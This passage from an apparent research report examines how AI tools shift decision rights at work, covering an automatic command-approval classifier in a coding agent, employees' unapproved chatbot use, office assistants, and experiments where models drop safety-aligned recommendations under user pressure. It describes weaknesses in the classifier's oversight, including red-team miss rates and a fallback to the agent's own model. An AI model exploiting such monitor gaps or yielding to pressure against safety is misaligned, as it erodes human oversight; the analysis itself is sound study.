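That is five times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Yan's study used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. The tasks and people differed too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the testers did poorly partly because of the prompts they had to read.

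Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a firm that surveyed its staff about whether they still had real authority would have missed the differences.

### Who holds which right in auto mode

| Question | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| What is the task? | User | User |
| Which mode does a session start in? | Vendor, unless an administrator or user changes it | Vendor, unless an administrator or user changes it |
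| What is too risky to allow? | User, prompt by prompt | Vendor's rules, with changes by users and administrators |
| May this command run? | User | Classifier |

Administrators can set the mode in which sessions start, but according to Anthropic, staff can still switch to auto mode unless an administrator disables it. Users and administrators can also require a person to approve chosen actions, such as sending code to a shared repository.

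Anthropic writes the classifier's instructions for working out what a command does and whether the user agreed to it. Customers can edit the lists of systems to trust, things to block and exceptions. Anthropic's rules can also bind the user. For example, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

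Users may also lose some control over the plan. According to Anthropic, when the agent presents a plan, the first menu option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode". With one click, the user approves the plan and gives up the right to approve the commands that follow. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, and those questions gave users a say in the approach.

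Fama and Jensen's principle is that whoever proposes a decision shouldn't also approve it. Auto mode partly follows this, since the classifier is separate and never receives the agent's arguments. But Anthropic makes both models, and if the usual reviewing model is unavailable, the software may use the session's own model instead. Models with similar training may miss the same dangers, and no published test measures this risk separately.

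A single change to an automatic reviewer also affects every later decision it makes. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic gave it more context and cut its miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Improving thousands of human reviewers through training would take longer, but a bad change to the classifier's rules would spread just as fast as a good one.

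### Approval without a person to override

None of the earlier studies of overrides covers a machine that approves actions. Boston's rankings, Allegheny County's scores and the job tests all went to a person who could decide otherwise. Allegheny's default for high-risk reports came closest to an automatic decision, but a supervisor still saw each report. A developer in auto mode never sees most of the commands the classifier allows, so she has no chance to override those approvals.

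A user can overrule the automatic reviewer's refusals. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of auto mode sessions included a refusal, according to Anthropic. The user is more likely to notice wrong refusals than wrong approvals, because a refusal interrupts her work, while a wrong approval may not come to light for weeks. Anthropic or an administrator may adjust the rules in response to complaints, but most complaints will be requests to loosen them.

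The hotline workers' resistance to wrong scores has no obvious equivalent here either. They could use what they knew about a family when they made a decision. A developer may know that a database labelled "test" holds live customer records, but the classifier can take this into account only if she has mentioned it in her instructions or someone has written it into the settings. She has to work out which facts the classifier will need before she knows what the agent will try to do, which is a new form of Jensen and Meckling's problem of knowledge that is hard to pass on.

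## Workers who use AI tools without their employer's approval

The inspectors, hotline workers and clinicians in the earlier cases used software their employers had chosen. Many office workers now choose their own by opening a chatbot in a browser, a practice often called "shadow AI". Surveys show that it is common, but their estimates vary, partly because they measure different things.

### Four decisions a worker can make alone

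Suppose a support worker has to answer a long complaint about a late delivery. Her firm provides no AI tool, so she pastes the complaint into a free chatbot, edits the draft it produces, and sends it to the customer. She has decided to use this chatbot, to have it draft the reply, to send the customer's details to an outside company, and to tell nobody.

Most employers would claim the right to choose the tool and to decide what data leaves the firm. The worker may already decide how to write the letter. Many firms have never considered whether she should mention the chatbot, but that choice affects who can exercise the other rights, since a team leader who doesn't know about the chatbot can't object to it. He also has less reason to check the letter for an invented delivery date if he thinks she wrote it herself.

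The worker could not have adopted a risk score in this way. Allegheny County's score needed the county's records on families, and the hiring test needed data on how past applicants had performed in the job. Somebody also had to build each model for one particular decision and get its output to the people making that decision. A chatbot is ready to use on many tasks, and the worker types in the facts of the case. That makes it easy to adopt, but also means she can seldom get much help without disclosing some data.

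*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among German employees. More than 80% of AI users used a text-processing tool, whether or not their employer had introduced their main AI tool. About half of those whose main tool came from their employer also used a diagnostic tool, compared with about 30% of the others. The survey asked only who had introduced each person's main tool, so some of that 30% may have got their diagnostic tool from their employer.

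Firms can also start using generative AI at little cost. Among German establishments that used it in 2025, 90% had staff using generally available models and only 16% had bought a model trained on their own data, according to *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). In the previous financial year, 45% had spent any money on generative AI.

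### What the surveys count

The German survey is among the best sources because it used a representative sample and contacted employees independently of their employers. It found that 64% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced their main tool. Around 43% of all employees therefore relied mainly on a tool their employer had not introduced. The employer may have forbidden the tool, agreed to it, ignored it or never heard of it.

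In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked Danish workers about their employers' chatbot policies. In late 2024, 43% said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it prohibited them. About 30% reported none of these policies, so it is unclear what would count as unapproved use for them.

Three other surveys cover more countries or ask more directly about approval. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers workers in 47 countries. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports on a survey of staff at large organisations by Lenovo, which sells computers and workplace technology services. MarketingProfs summarises a survey of workers in the United States by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site.

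| Survey and sponsor | Who answered, and when | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues, for the German labour ministry | 9,410 employees, July–December 2024 | AI users whose main tool did not come from their employer | About two-thirds of users |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, funded by University of Chicago research centres | About 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, November–December 2024 | Workers whose employer prohibited chatbots | 6% of workers |
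| University of Melbourne and KPMG | More than 32,000 workers, November 2024–January 2025 | AI users who had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to | 56% of users |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time staff at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, December 2025–January 2026 | Workers using AI outside the oversight of the IT department | Between one-fifth and one-third of workers |
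| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults, August 2025 | Workers using AI tools that their employer had not approved | 59% of workers |

Published figures for unapproved use range from about 20% to more than 90%, and much of the spread comes from surveys using different denominators. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, of whom 60 use AI and 30 use an unapproved tool. The rate of unapproved use is 30% among all workers but 50% among AI users. If a survey instead reports the share of companies where anyone uses an unapproved tool, this firm counts towards that share, which may approach 100%.

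The headline of Salesforce's *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work* uses the second method, and MIT's Project NANDA used the third. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*, reports the project's finding that employees regularly used personal AI tools in over 90% of companies, while only 40% had bought official subscriptions. If 5% of workers used personal tools, a company with 50 staff would have a 92% chance of having at least one such worker (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The project also relied on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders, so it provides little evidence of how many workers use personal tools.

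The figures also depend on how the question is worded. In Lenovo's survey, a marketing team with its own paid subscription might count as outside IT oversight even if the marketing director had signed the contract. Questions about secrecy produce lower figures. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, cites two Australian surveys from 2024 in which 27% of workers and 21% of white-collar workers, respectively, were using generative AI secretly.

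Companies that sell security or managed software also benefit from alarming figures, so they have a reason to choose the broadest definition, though that doesn't make their counts false. The German survey is the better guide to how common unapproved use is, and the US survey is more useful for its follow-up question about managers.

### Local permission and defiance

The US survey suggests that when workers use unapproved AI tools, much of the authority over that choice has moved from the firm to line managers rather than to the workers themselves. Among people using unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. The MarketingProfs summary could be read as applying this figure to all workers, but Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* attributes it to users of unapproved tools. A further 16% said their manager did not care, according to *Shadow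 AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*.

Out of every 100 workers, about 34 used an unapproved tool with their manager's support and about 9 with a manager who didn't care. Only about 16 used one when their manager was neither supportive nor indifferent, and some of those managers may not have known. Workers reported this themselves, and people who break a rule may exaggerate how relaxed their manager is about it.

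A line manager may have no formal right to approve software. If she lets her team use an AI tool anyway, she makes a decision that belongs to the IT department or head office, and she gains more real authority over the choice of tool than the worker does. Head office is like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's account. It keeps the formal right to decide but can't exercise it because it knows too little about what teams are doing.

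Senior staff are also the most likely to use unapproved AI tools. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports that 93% of executives and senior managers in the US survey use them, as do 73% of managers and 62% of professionals, compared with 59% of workers overall. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a similar gap in a survey by the company TrustedTech, in which 65% of decision-makers and 31% of the employees below them used unapproved AI. An executive who could have approved the tool herself, or asked a colleague to, hasn't taken a decision away from her superiors in the way a junior clerk might have.

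Few workers in Denmark appear to use chatbots in defiance of a ban. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers banned chatbots, use was about a third of the baseline rate. If the baseline was 47%, the rate they give for typical workers without encouragement, about 16% of workers under a ban had used a chatbot anyway. Only 6% of workers were under a ban, so those who used chatbots anyway made up about 1% of everyone in the survey.

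Using AI tools against an employer's rules may be more common where more employers prohibit AI tools. EY (2025) found that a quarter of Australian workers were not permitted to use them, compared with 6% in the Danish survey. That gap could exaggerate the difference between the two countries. The Danish survey covered only occupations in which chatbots are useful, and some Australians may have answered "not permitted" because nobody had given them permission.

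Whether workers hide their AI use is a poor measure of whether they are defying their employer. In a Slack survey published by Salesforce, 42% of Australian desk workers were uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks. The most common reasons people gave for hiding it were that it felt like cheating and that they feared looking lazy or less competent. Workers who have permission to use AI could have the same worries.

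Employers are often unsure whether their staff use private AI tools. The German industry association Bitkom surveyed 604 firms with at least 20 employees. Such use was widespread at 8% of them and limited to isolated cases at 17%. Another 41% were not certain whether it happened, and 29% were sure it did not. When a firm doesn't know, the worker has real authority over all four decisions, at least until something goes wrong.

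A worker who uses AI without approval may not keep all the authority she gains by doing so. If she sends a chatbot's letter without reading it, she has chosen the method in her employer's place but has left the content to the software. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of AI users said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, a figure that includes the 24% of users who had done so only rarely.

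### Employers' influence on who uses AI

Workers often start using chatbots without being told to, but many more use them when their employers encourage it. Humlum and Vestergaard compared similar workers in the same occupations and found that 83% of those who were encouraged used chatbots, compared with 47% of those who were not. Daily use was 21% with encouragement and 8% without. *The AI Workplace*, a survey by the consultancy Irrational Labs, found that 79% of workers whose managers endorsed AI used it, compared with 34% of those whose managers did not.

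The encouragement was not randomly assigned, so firms may encourage chatbots because their staff already like them. Still, the Danish result held when Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for workers' tasks and their firms' age, size and productivity.

Workers also refuse tools that their employer wants them to use. WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, surveyed 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, reports that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. The article's headline figure of 80% who "outright refuse" adds the 33% who had not used AI at all, but WalkMe's report describes those people as not yet reached. Someone who bypassed a tool once in the month may also have used it on all the other days. Still, the finding shows that workers who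 control how they do their work can use that control to avoid AI as well as to use it.

### A start-up and a biotech company

*GenAI Adoption in Organizations* (2025), a conference paper from Copenhagen Business School, uses 19 interviews to compare a small online retailer with a large, established biotech company. The retailer quickly tried out language models and put them to work. The biotech company had formally committed to generative AI, but its front-line staff struggled to make meaningful use of it.

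The paper calls this mismatch "decision incongruence" and attributes it to entrenched routines, unclear reasons for decisions and authority split among many people, rather than to a lack of resources. In a firm like the retailer, someone who wants to try a chatbot can probably ask the person who decides. In a large company, she may need separate approval from IT, legal staff and her own department, and a delay from any of them can leave her with little freedom to use AI even if the company has formally committed to it.

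The interviews do not measure unapproved use. The two companies also differ in more than size. A biotech company has valuable research data and strict regulators, so it would probably be more cautious than a retailer even if it had only 20 employees.

Survey evidence on firm size is mixed. One survey cited by Jobs and Skills Australia found that 81% of white-collar workers used AI at firms with up to 100 staff, compared with 93% at firms with more than 5,000. Staff at the largest firms were also more open with their employers about using it (83%, compared with 57% at small firms). In Denmark, large firms were more likely to have their own chatbot but no more likely to encourage staff to use one. Age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement among firms employing people in the same occupation. Similar firms made different choices,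 so size is a weak guide to how much latitude a worker has.

### How employers took some of the rights back

Many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT at first because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. By late 2024, outright bans were rare and 38% of firms had their own chatbot. Danske Bank, the country's largest bank, launched one of the first, DanskeGPT, in March 2024. These in-house chatbots are often little more than ChatGPT with the company's own security settings and instructions.

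With a chatbot of this kind, the firm chooses the tool and controls where the data goes, which the worker used to do herself. She still decides when to use the tool and what to do with the answer. This division seems sensible because the firm knows more about its contracts and data risks, and the worker knows more about her tasks. It works only if the approved tool is good enough. In the US survey, 52% of workers said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only a third said these fully met their needs.

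The Australian law firm MinterEllison planned to give its lawyers three AI tools and training, and expected at least 80% of lawyers and partners to use AI daily by March 2025. Lawyers there lose some control over how they work, as well as over which tools they use. The news publication Crikey instead banned generative AI for anything that readers expect its staff to write or make.

Findings from the University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that bans may not work. Among AI users at organisations that had banned generative AI, 67% said they used AI in ways that broke the rules, such as uploading company information to public tools. The figure was 56% where a policy guided AI use and 33% where there was no policy. But a ban makes ordinary use a violation and also reduces the number of users, so the higher percentage may not mean that bans fail.

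A higher rate of rule-breaking among AI users can't establish that bans fail, because fewer workers may use AI under a ban. The Danish figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 47 out of 100 workers use AI at a firm with no policy and a third of them break its rules, which makes about 16 rule-breakers. If 16 out of 100 workers use AI at a firm with a ban and two-thirds of them break the rules, that firm has only about 11. This is only an illustration, since it combines surveys from different countries.

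There is less evidence about monitoring. Lichtenberg reports that 78% of the executives in WalkMe's survey wanted to discipline staff for unapproved AI use, yet only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. Of the same executives, 62% thought people overstated the risk of unapproved AI compared with the risk of not using AI. An employer with views like these keeps its formal right to decide but rarely enforces it. Technical controls can be firmer where the employer manages the software; for example, an administrator can disable auto mode in Claude Code. These controls do not apply to a chatbot on a worker's own phone.

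Many workers seem willing to give some of these rights back. In Lenovo's survey, 70% said that stricter policies on employees' use of AI would reassure them, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. Clear rules would protect workers who now have to guess what they may paste into a chatbot. The German trade union federation DGB's *einblick Sonderausgabe KI* (2026) lists liability for data breaches among the unsettled questions when staff use private accounts for work. The DGB also wants clearer rules on employees' say over AI. A worker who privately chooses her own tool does not secure that say for her colleagues.

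### A choice the earlier studies took for granted

Studies of risk scores and rankings begin after an employer has chosen the tool, supplied the data and decided who will see the output. Boston's inspectors could skip a restaurant that an algorithm had picked, but they had no reason to use an algorithm of their own. How often workers overrode the tool in such a study therefore cannot predict who will choose the tool.

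In the older studies, some restaurant inspectors never opened their department's recommendations, so it is unsurprising that workers also leave a company's AI tools unused. Workers in those studies who ignored the employer's tool relied on their own judgement instead, but a worker can now use the answer from a different AI tool.

This makes newer override rates harder to interpret. Suppose a firm's assistant drafts 100 replies and staff discard 40 of them. The log records 40 overrides, and a manager may conclude that people wrote 40 of the replies. If staff used a private chatbot for 15 of the replacements, they wrote only 25 themselves. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of AI users had free public tools and 42% had tools from their employer, so at least 12% had both. A firm that wants to know who is deciding therefore has to ask staff what they used instead of its software, and staff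 will answer honestly only if they won't be punished for admitting they used other tools.

Arntz and colleagues point to a better precedent in research on user innovation, which finds that people often adapt or develop technology outside their organisation's formal channels. Jensen and Meckling's theory also helps, because workers usually know more than head office about which of their tasks a chatbot could speed up. The theory explains why a firm might give workers the right to choose a tool, but it doesn't predict that so many would start using one before the firm had decided.

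## General-purpose assistants across a whole working day

General-purpose assistants are not designed for one particular decision. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tool for summarising, drafting and finding information, on the web or in any company file the worker has permission to open. A worker might use it twenty times in a day without receiving a recommendation to accept or refuse.

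The assistant's role in a decision can also change from one request to the next. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and found 17 roles for the model. When they tried different roles on real diagnostic cases, the role could change the model's output. An office worker may switch the assistant from summarising to judging by rephrasing her question.

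### One budget decision in five steps

Suppose an operations manager has $100,000 to spend before the end of the year, and eight teams have asked for money. She uses an assistant throughout.

| Step | What the assistant produces | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Seven of the eight requests, because she lacks permission to open the file containing the eighth | Assumes that she has them all |
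| Summarising | One paragraph on a 30-page maintenance report, without its warning about the loading dock | Reads the paragraph |
| Framing | Three spending plans, with the cost and payback time of each | Picks the second |
| Drafting | A memo to the finance director with 12 amounts | Changes one amount and sends it |
| Replying | Emails inviting the unsuccessful teams to apply again in March | Sends them unchanged |

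The finance director approves the memo. He and the manager have the same formal rights as before, but repairing the loading dock was never an option, and the emails commit the manager to a second round of applications she hadn't planned.

Her override rate depends on what counts as an override. She changed one of the 12 amounts (8%) and turned down two of the three plans (67%). If any edit to the memo counts, the rate is 100%. None of these figures reflects the missing request or the missing warning, because she couldn't reject something she never saw.

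Dixon's method of treating delegated authority as a weight doesn't solve the problem, because it requires a record of what the manager would have done on her own, and she may have had no plan before she asked the assistant for one. If she asked which projects would pay for themselves soonest, she narrowed the comparison herself, and a log of the assistant's output without her questions would be misleading.

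An employer could instead give the assistant to some managers at random and compare what they fund with what the other managers fund. If 30% of managers without it repaired the loading dock and only 10% of those with it did, the assistant would have changed at least 20 in every 100 decisions. This comparison covers all five steps, including what never reached the manager. It would not show which step mattered, or whether the managers with the assistant chose worse. Field experiments on office assistants have mostly measured how people spend their time and whom they work with, which is only indirect evidence about who decides.

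### Email, meetings and documents

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot but did not have to use it. The researchers tracked all the workers' activity in Microsoft's software for six months. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

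Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email (the earlier average was 11.7). Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours for people who became regular users because they were given access, with regular use defined as using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This estimate attributes the whole saving to regular users, so the true figure for them is lower if occasional users also saved time.

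Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before and took no longer to reply. Their time in meetings did not detectably change, even though they used Copilot most often in the meeting software. The share of meetings that they joined late or left early rose by about half a percentage point. Regular users finished co-written documents about 25% sooner, but the number of documents for which they were the main editor hardly changed.

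Dillon and colleagues conclude that people mainly changed the habits they could change alone. A worker can decide how to deal with her own inbox, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. Copilot may instead have made meetings more efficient, and people may have filled the time saved with other work, such as brainstorming. However, the kinds of meeting they attended changed little, which counts against this explanation.

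On this reading, where the assistant made a difference depended on the decision rights people already had. The closest measure in the data of a person's responsibilities is the number of documents she mainly edits, and it shows no sign that those responsibilities had shifted.

But the typical worker with Copilot had only one close colleague who also had it. Results were similar for workers whose colleagues had more access, though even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole department uses an assistant and reorganises its work.

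The activity data also can't show who decided what the emails said, because Dillon and colleagues did not observe the emails' content. If a manager reads only a summary of a long thread before agreeing to a deadline, the data look the same whether or not the summary left out an engineer's objection.

### More questions for the technical staff

An assistant might make people need their colleagues less, or give them more reason to talk. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. One group received an assistant that drew on the firm's information, and the other worked as usual.

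After three months, the employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks. HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a summary of the study, reports that they gained an average of 7.8 collaboration ties, compared with 1.1 in the other group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing ties, compared with 0.8. They consulted more colleagues and were consulted by more.

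An earlier abstract of the study, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. The specialists' position in the knowledge network improved more, but the generalists' output rose more. According to HCL Review, the generalists handled about 3.6 more projects each, a gain about 2.5 projects larger than the specialists'.

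HCL Review attributes the difference to what each group knows. An assistant can find and combine information that people used to get from sales staff, but cannot easily replace a technician's deeper expertise. This is plausible, but the explanation for the wider effect is less settled. The earlier abstract proposed that the assistant makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator, while the revised version proposes instead that it frees up time for collaboration. Both add that it makes each person a more valuable source of knowledge. Part of the theory changed while the main findings stayed the same, so the findings evidently fit more than one explanation.

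The two versions also describe the random assignment differently, with teams assigned in the earlier one and members of teams in the revised one. If whole teams received the assistant together, the experiment compared 42 units, and its results are less certain than if 316 employees had been assigned individually.

A person can be consulted more often without gaining the right to decide. Suppose a salesperson asks a technician whether a customer's old servers can run a new product. If she may sell it even when he says no, he has only given advice. If the firm forbids the sale without his approval, he has formal authority over that question. He can also have real authority without such a rule, if she always follows his answer because she cannot judge it herself.

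A count of ties does not distinguish these cases. Extra consultation could reduce each adviser's influence, since a salesperson who asks five technicians instead of one can choose the answer that suits her. People may be asking some of the new questions to check what the assistant told them, which would give technicians a larger part in the checking step. To find out whether technicians had gained authority, the firm would need to record what the salesperson intended before she asked, what the technician advised, and what she then did.

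### Working with fewer colleagues

Programmers seem to have moved in the opposite direction. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied open-source software developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and is a separate product from the office assistant.

GitHub used a secret ranking to give developers on its most popular projects free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been similar in other ways. Coding's share of activity was 5.4 percentage points higher among eligible developers, from a baseline of about 44%. The share for project management, such as discussing problems and reviewing other people's contributions, was 10 points lower, from about 40%. Eligible developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer peers, from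 a baseline of 22.

The direction of these effects is believable, but they look too large for the change in Copilot use that supposedly caused them. Eligibility raised the share of developers who ever tried the tool from about 10% to 16%. Even if all of those extra users had gone from doing nothing but project management to doing none, the average would have fallen by only 6 points. Existing users may have used the tool more, and their teammates may have changed their habits. But the projects on either side of the cut-off may also have differed in ways the researchers' checks missed.

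Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that developers asked Copilot for help they would otherwise have sought from other people. This need not conflict with the experiment at the technology services firm. A coding tool can often supply the missing line of code, whereas a salesperson who wants to promise a customer something unusual still needs the technician. Whether people rely less on a colleague may therefore depend on whether the software can provide what the colleague used to.

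*The Cybernetic Teammate* provides firmer evidence that an assistant can replace some of a colleague's contribution. In the experiment, 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or with a partner, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it. A firm might reasonably respond by giving such jobs to one person, which would save a salary but also remove someone who could have objected to the proposal before it reached a manager.

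People may also take over decisions their colleagues used to make. Xingqi Maggie Ye observed a 200-person technology company in the United States for eight months and conducted more than 40 interviews. She and Aruna Ranganathan described this continuing research in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that employees with AI tools began doing work that someone else would previously have done. They also sent prompts during breaks and in the evening, and kept several tasks going at once.

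The wider range of tasks matters most for decision rights. If a marketing manager uses an assistant to write a small program instead of asking an engineer, the engineer loses the chance to refuse, and the manager also decides how the program stores customers' data. Nobody has formally given her that decision, and she may not realise she has made it.

Dillon and colleagues found no such shift in responsibilities, but they measured activity in Microsoft's software when few of the workers' colleagues had the tool. Ye studied a company where access was broad, and she could ask people what they now attempted. But her study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from the company's growth or its management. Her study is good evidence that jobs can widen in this way, but not of how often they do.

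Ye warned that constant switching between tasks can impair judgement. A manager who works this way resembles Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior. Ye and Ranganathan recommend short pauses before major decisions, during which someone must raise a counterargument. Such pauses would also help researchers. If the operations manager had to write down her preferred plan and one objection to it before sending the memo, her employer could compare her view with the assistant's at a fixed point.

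### Real authority through the choice of options

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still sign off. He combines Aghion and Tirole's account with findings from psychology and economics that people's choices depend on how options are presented and which is the default. In the budget example, the manager freely chose among three plans, but a comparison that included safety might have led her to choose a different one.

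Park focuses mainly on the company that supplies the model. Vendors train their models to favour values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. An employer can add its own instructions, and its staff can phrase their questions as they like, but neither can undo the training. Park therefore describes two layers of delegation, in which the employer delegates judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set.

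He represents those limits as a maximum distance that the model's recommendations can move from their starting point. If the model initially recommends one of two options with probability *p*, the distance it must move before it favours neither is:

$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

This distance is about 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%, so a strong initial preference is much harder to reverse. Outsiders cannot observe how far a vendor's training lets a model move. Park instead tested whether pressure from the user would reverse the model's recommendations.

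Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted vendors' published values and another that served the firm's immediate interests. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can halt production or carry on and monitor the contamination. He then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. He asked each question 50 times and counted a reversal when the model initially favoured the option that fitted the published values but chose it less than half the time under pressure.

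| Model | Combinations of dilemma and pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after further training | 57 | 5 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 1 (2%) |

The trained models clearly changed their recommendations less often, but it is harder to say whether that is a problem. Many food-safety managers would also halt production whatever the shareholders wanted, and a firm might value an adviser that holds its position. The 67% for the untrained Llama model also partly reflects initial preferences that were close to even. A model that answered at random would have produced a "reversal" about 44% of the time.

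Park's other experiment is closer to the budget decision. He asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, including how to allocate a budget. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, those shares were 28% and 42%. The two versions were about equally far from treating the groups equally, but they favoured different groups.

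This is good evidence that training can change default priorities, at least in one small model. Park also claims that better instructions cannot solve the problem, but he did not test instructions in the ranking experiment. An employer that told its assistant to put employees first might well get a different ranking.

No managers took part in either experiment, so the experiments don't show that a model's priorities affect what people approve. There is some reason to think these priorities could, because the eye surgeon accepted a draft's shorter waiting time. But he was reacting to a specific piece of advice, and a manager may notice a ranking that puts her shareholders fourth.

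### Staff briefs, consultants and search engines

Managers have always relied on others to frame their choices. An analyst decides which figures to put in a brief, a consultant recommends three strategies out of dozens, and a search engine ranks some pages above others. Aghion and Tirole's account of rubber-stamping executives predates AI assistants. If the operations manager used to depend on an analyst's brief, real authority may have moved from the analyst to the assistant, with little change in the manager's own.

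Park replies that a firm can change how it pays and monitors its staff, but cannot change how a vendor trains its assistant. This is true, but it doesn't distinguish assistants from the other examples. A firm cannot change a search engine's ranking either, and it has limited influence over what a consultancy wants to sell next year. It can usually switch vendors, just as it can switch consultancies.

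A better reason to think that assistants differ from risk scores and recommendation tools is that they can remove rivalry between advisers. Park cites economic work by Dewatripont and Tirole showing that competing advocates can correct each other's selective accounts. When eight teams each argue for their own budget, the maintenance team will make sure the manager hears its warning about the loading dock. If one assistant condenses all eight requests, it may leave that warning out.

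A shared assistant can also repeat an omission across the firm. Suppose ten departments each need a safety repair, and each has an analyst with a 10% chance of leaving it out of the brief. If the analysts' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten briefs omit the repair is one in ten billion. If all ten departments instead use the same assistant, which has a 10% chance of omitting such repairs from every brief and otherwise includes them all, that chance rises to 10%, although the average is still one omission per ten briefs. Real analysts share training and habits, so their mistakes would not be fully independent, but they would probably vary more than the output of a single system.

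An experiment could show whether an assistant's framing influences managers more than an analyst's. Managers would receive the same budget file with a brief from either an analyst or an assistant, and researchers would omit the loading dock repair from half of each kind. Suppose 40% of managers fund the repair when the brief mentions it. If omitting it reduces that share to 10% whoever wrote the brief, the sceptics are right about single decisions. If the share falls to 10% with the assistant but only to 25% with the analyst, the assistant's framing has more influence, perhaps because managers question an analyst about what is missing. Swapping the bylines on some briefs would show whether managers were responding to the text or to its supposed source.

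That experiment would not detect repeated omissions, because it treats each decision separately. A firm could look for them by introducing the assistant in some divisions before others and comparing what departments leave out of their budgets. The comparison with ordinary staff briefs would no longer hold if departments sharing an assistant increasingly overlooked the same things while those still using their own analysts did not.

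## What held for both kinds of tool

The nine cases measure such different things that ranking their percentages would mean little. They can still be compared on who formally decides, which step the software affects, and whether control seems to have shifted.

| Case | Tool | Step affected | Formal right | Sign of a change in real authority | Strength of evidence on authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
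| Restaurant inspectors | Risk ranking | Proposing | Inspectors choose visits, though their right to skip a listed restaurant is unclear | Little: they visited 58% of their own picks and under 30% of those only an algorithm chose | Moderate: one department, eight weeks |
| Hotline workers | Risk score with a default | Proposing | A supervisor must agree to close a high-scoring report | Some: investigations of the highest-risk reports rose from 58% to 71% | Fairly strong: real cases and accidental errors |
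| Hiring | Job test, AI interviewer | Gathering evidence before approval | Unchanged | Recruiters gave AI interviews less weight, and the AI's interviews ruled out fewer applicants early | Moderate: randomised interviews, indirect measures |
| Clinicians | Drafted replies | Proposing | Clinician approves and sends | At least 13 of 20 physicians missed each serious error | Good on use of drafts, weaker on missed errors |
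| Customer support | Suggested replies, chatbots | Proposing; with chatbots, also approving and sending | Staff for suggestions, company rules for chatbots | Customers asked for a manager less often | Moderate for suggestions, weak for chatbots |
| Developers | Coding agent | Proposing and carrying out | Developer, through prompts and standing permissions | Users approved 97% of prompts | Moderate: mostly the vendor's data |
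| Automatic review | Classifier | Approving | Users and administrators can choose the mode | Most commands run without a person seeing them | Strong that approval moved, weaker on whether this is safer |
| Unapproved tools | Chatbot the worker chose | Choosing the tool, then proposing | Usually the employer | Many line managers support tools the firm has not approved | Weak: self-reports with varying definitions |
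| General assistants | Office assistant | Proposing, by finding and framing options | Unchanged | Little direct evidence | Weak on authority, good on time use |

### Formal rights and everyday practice

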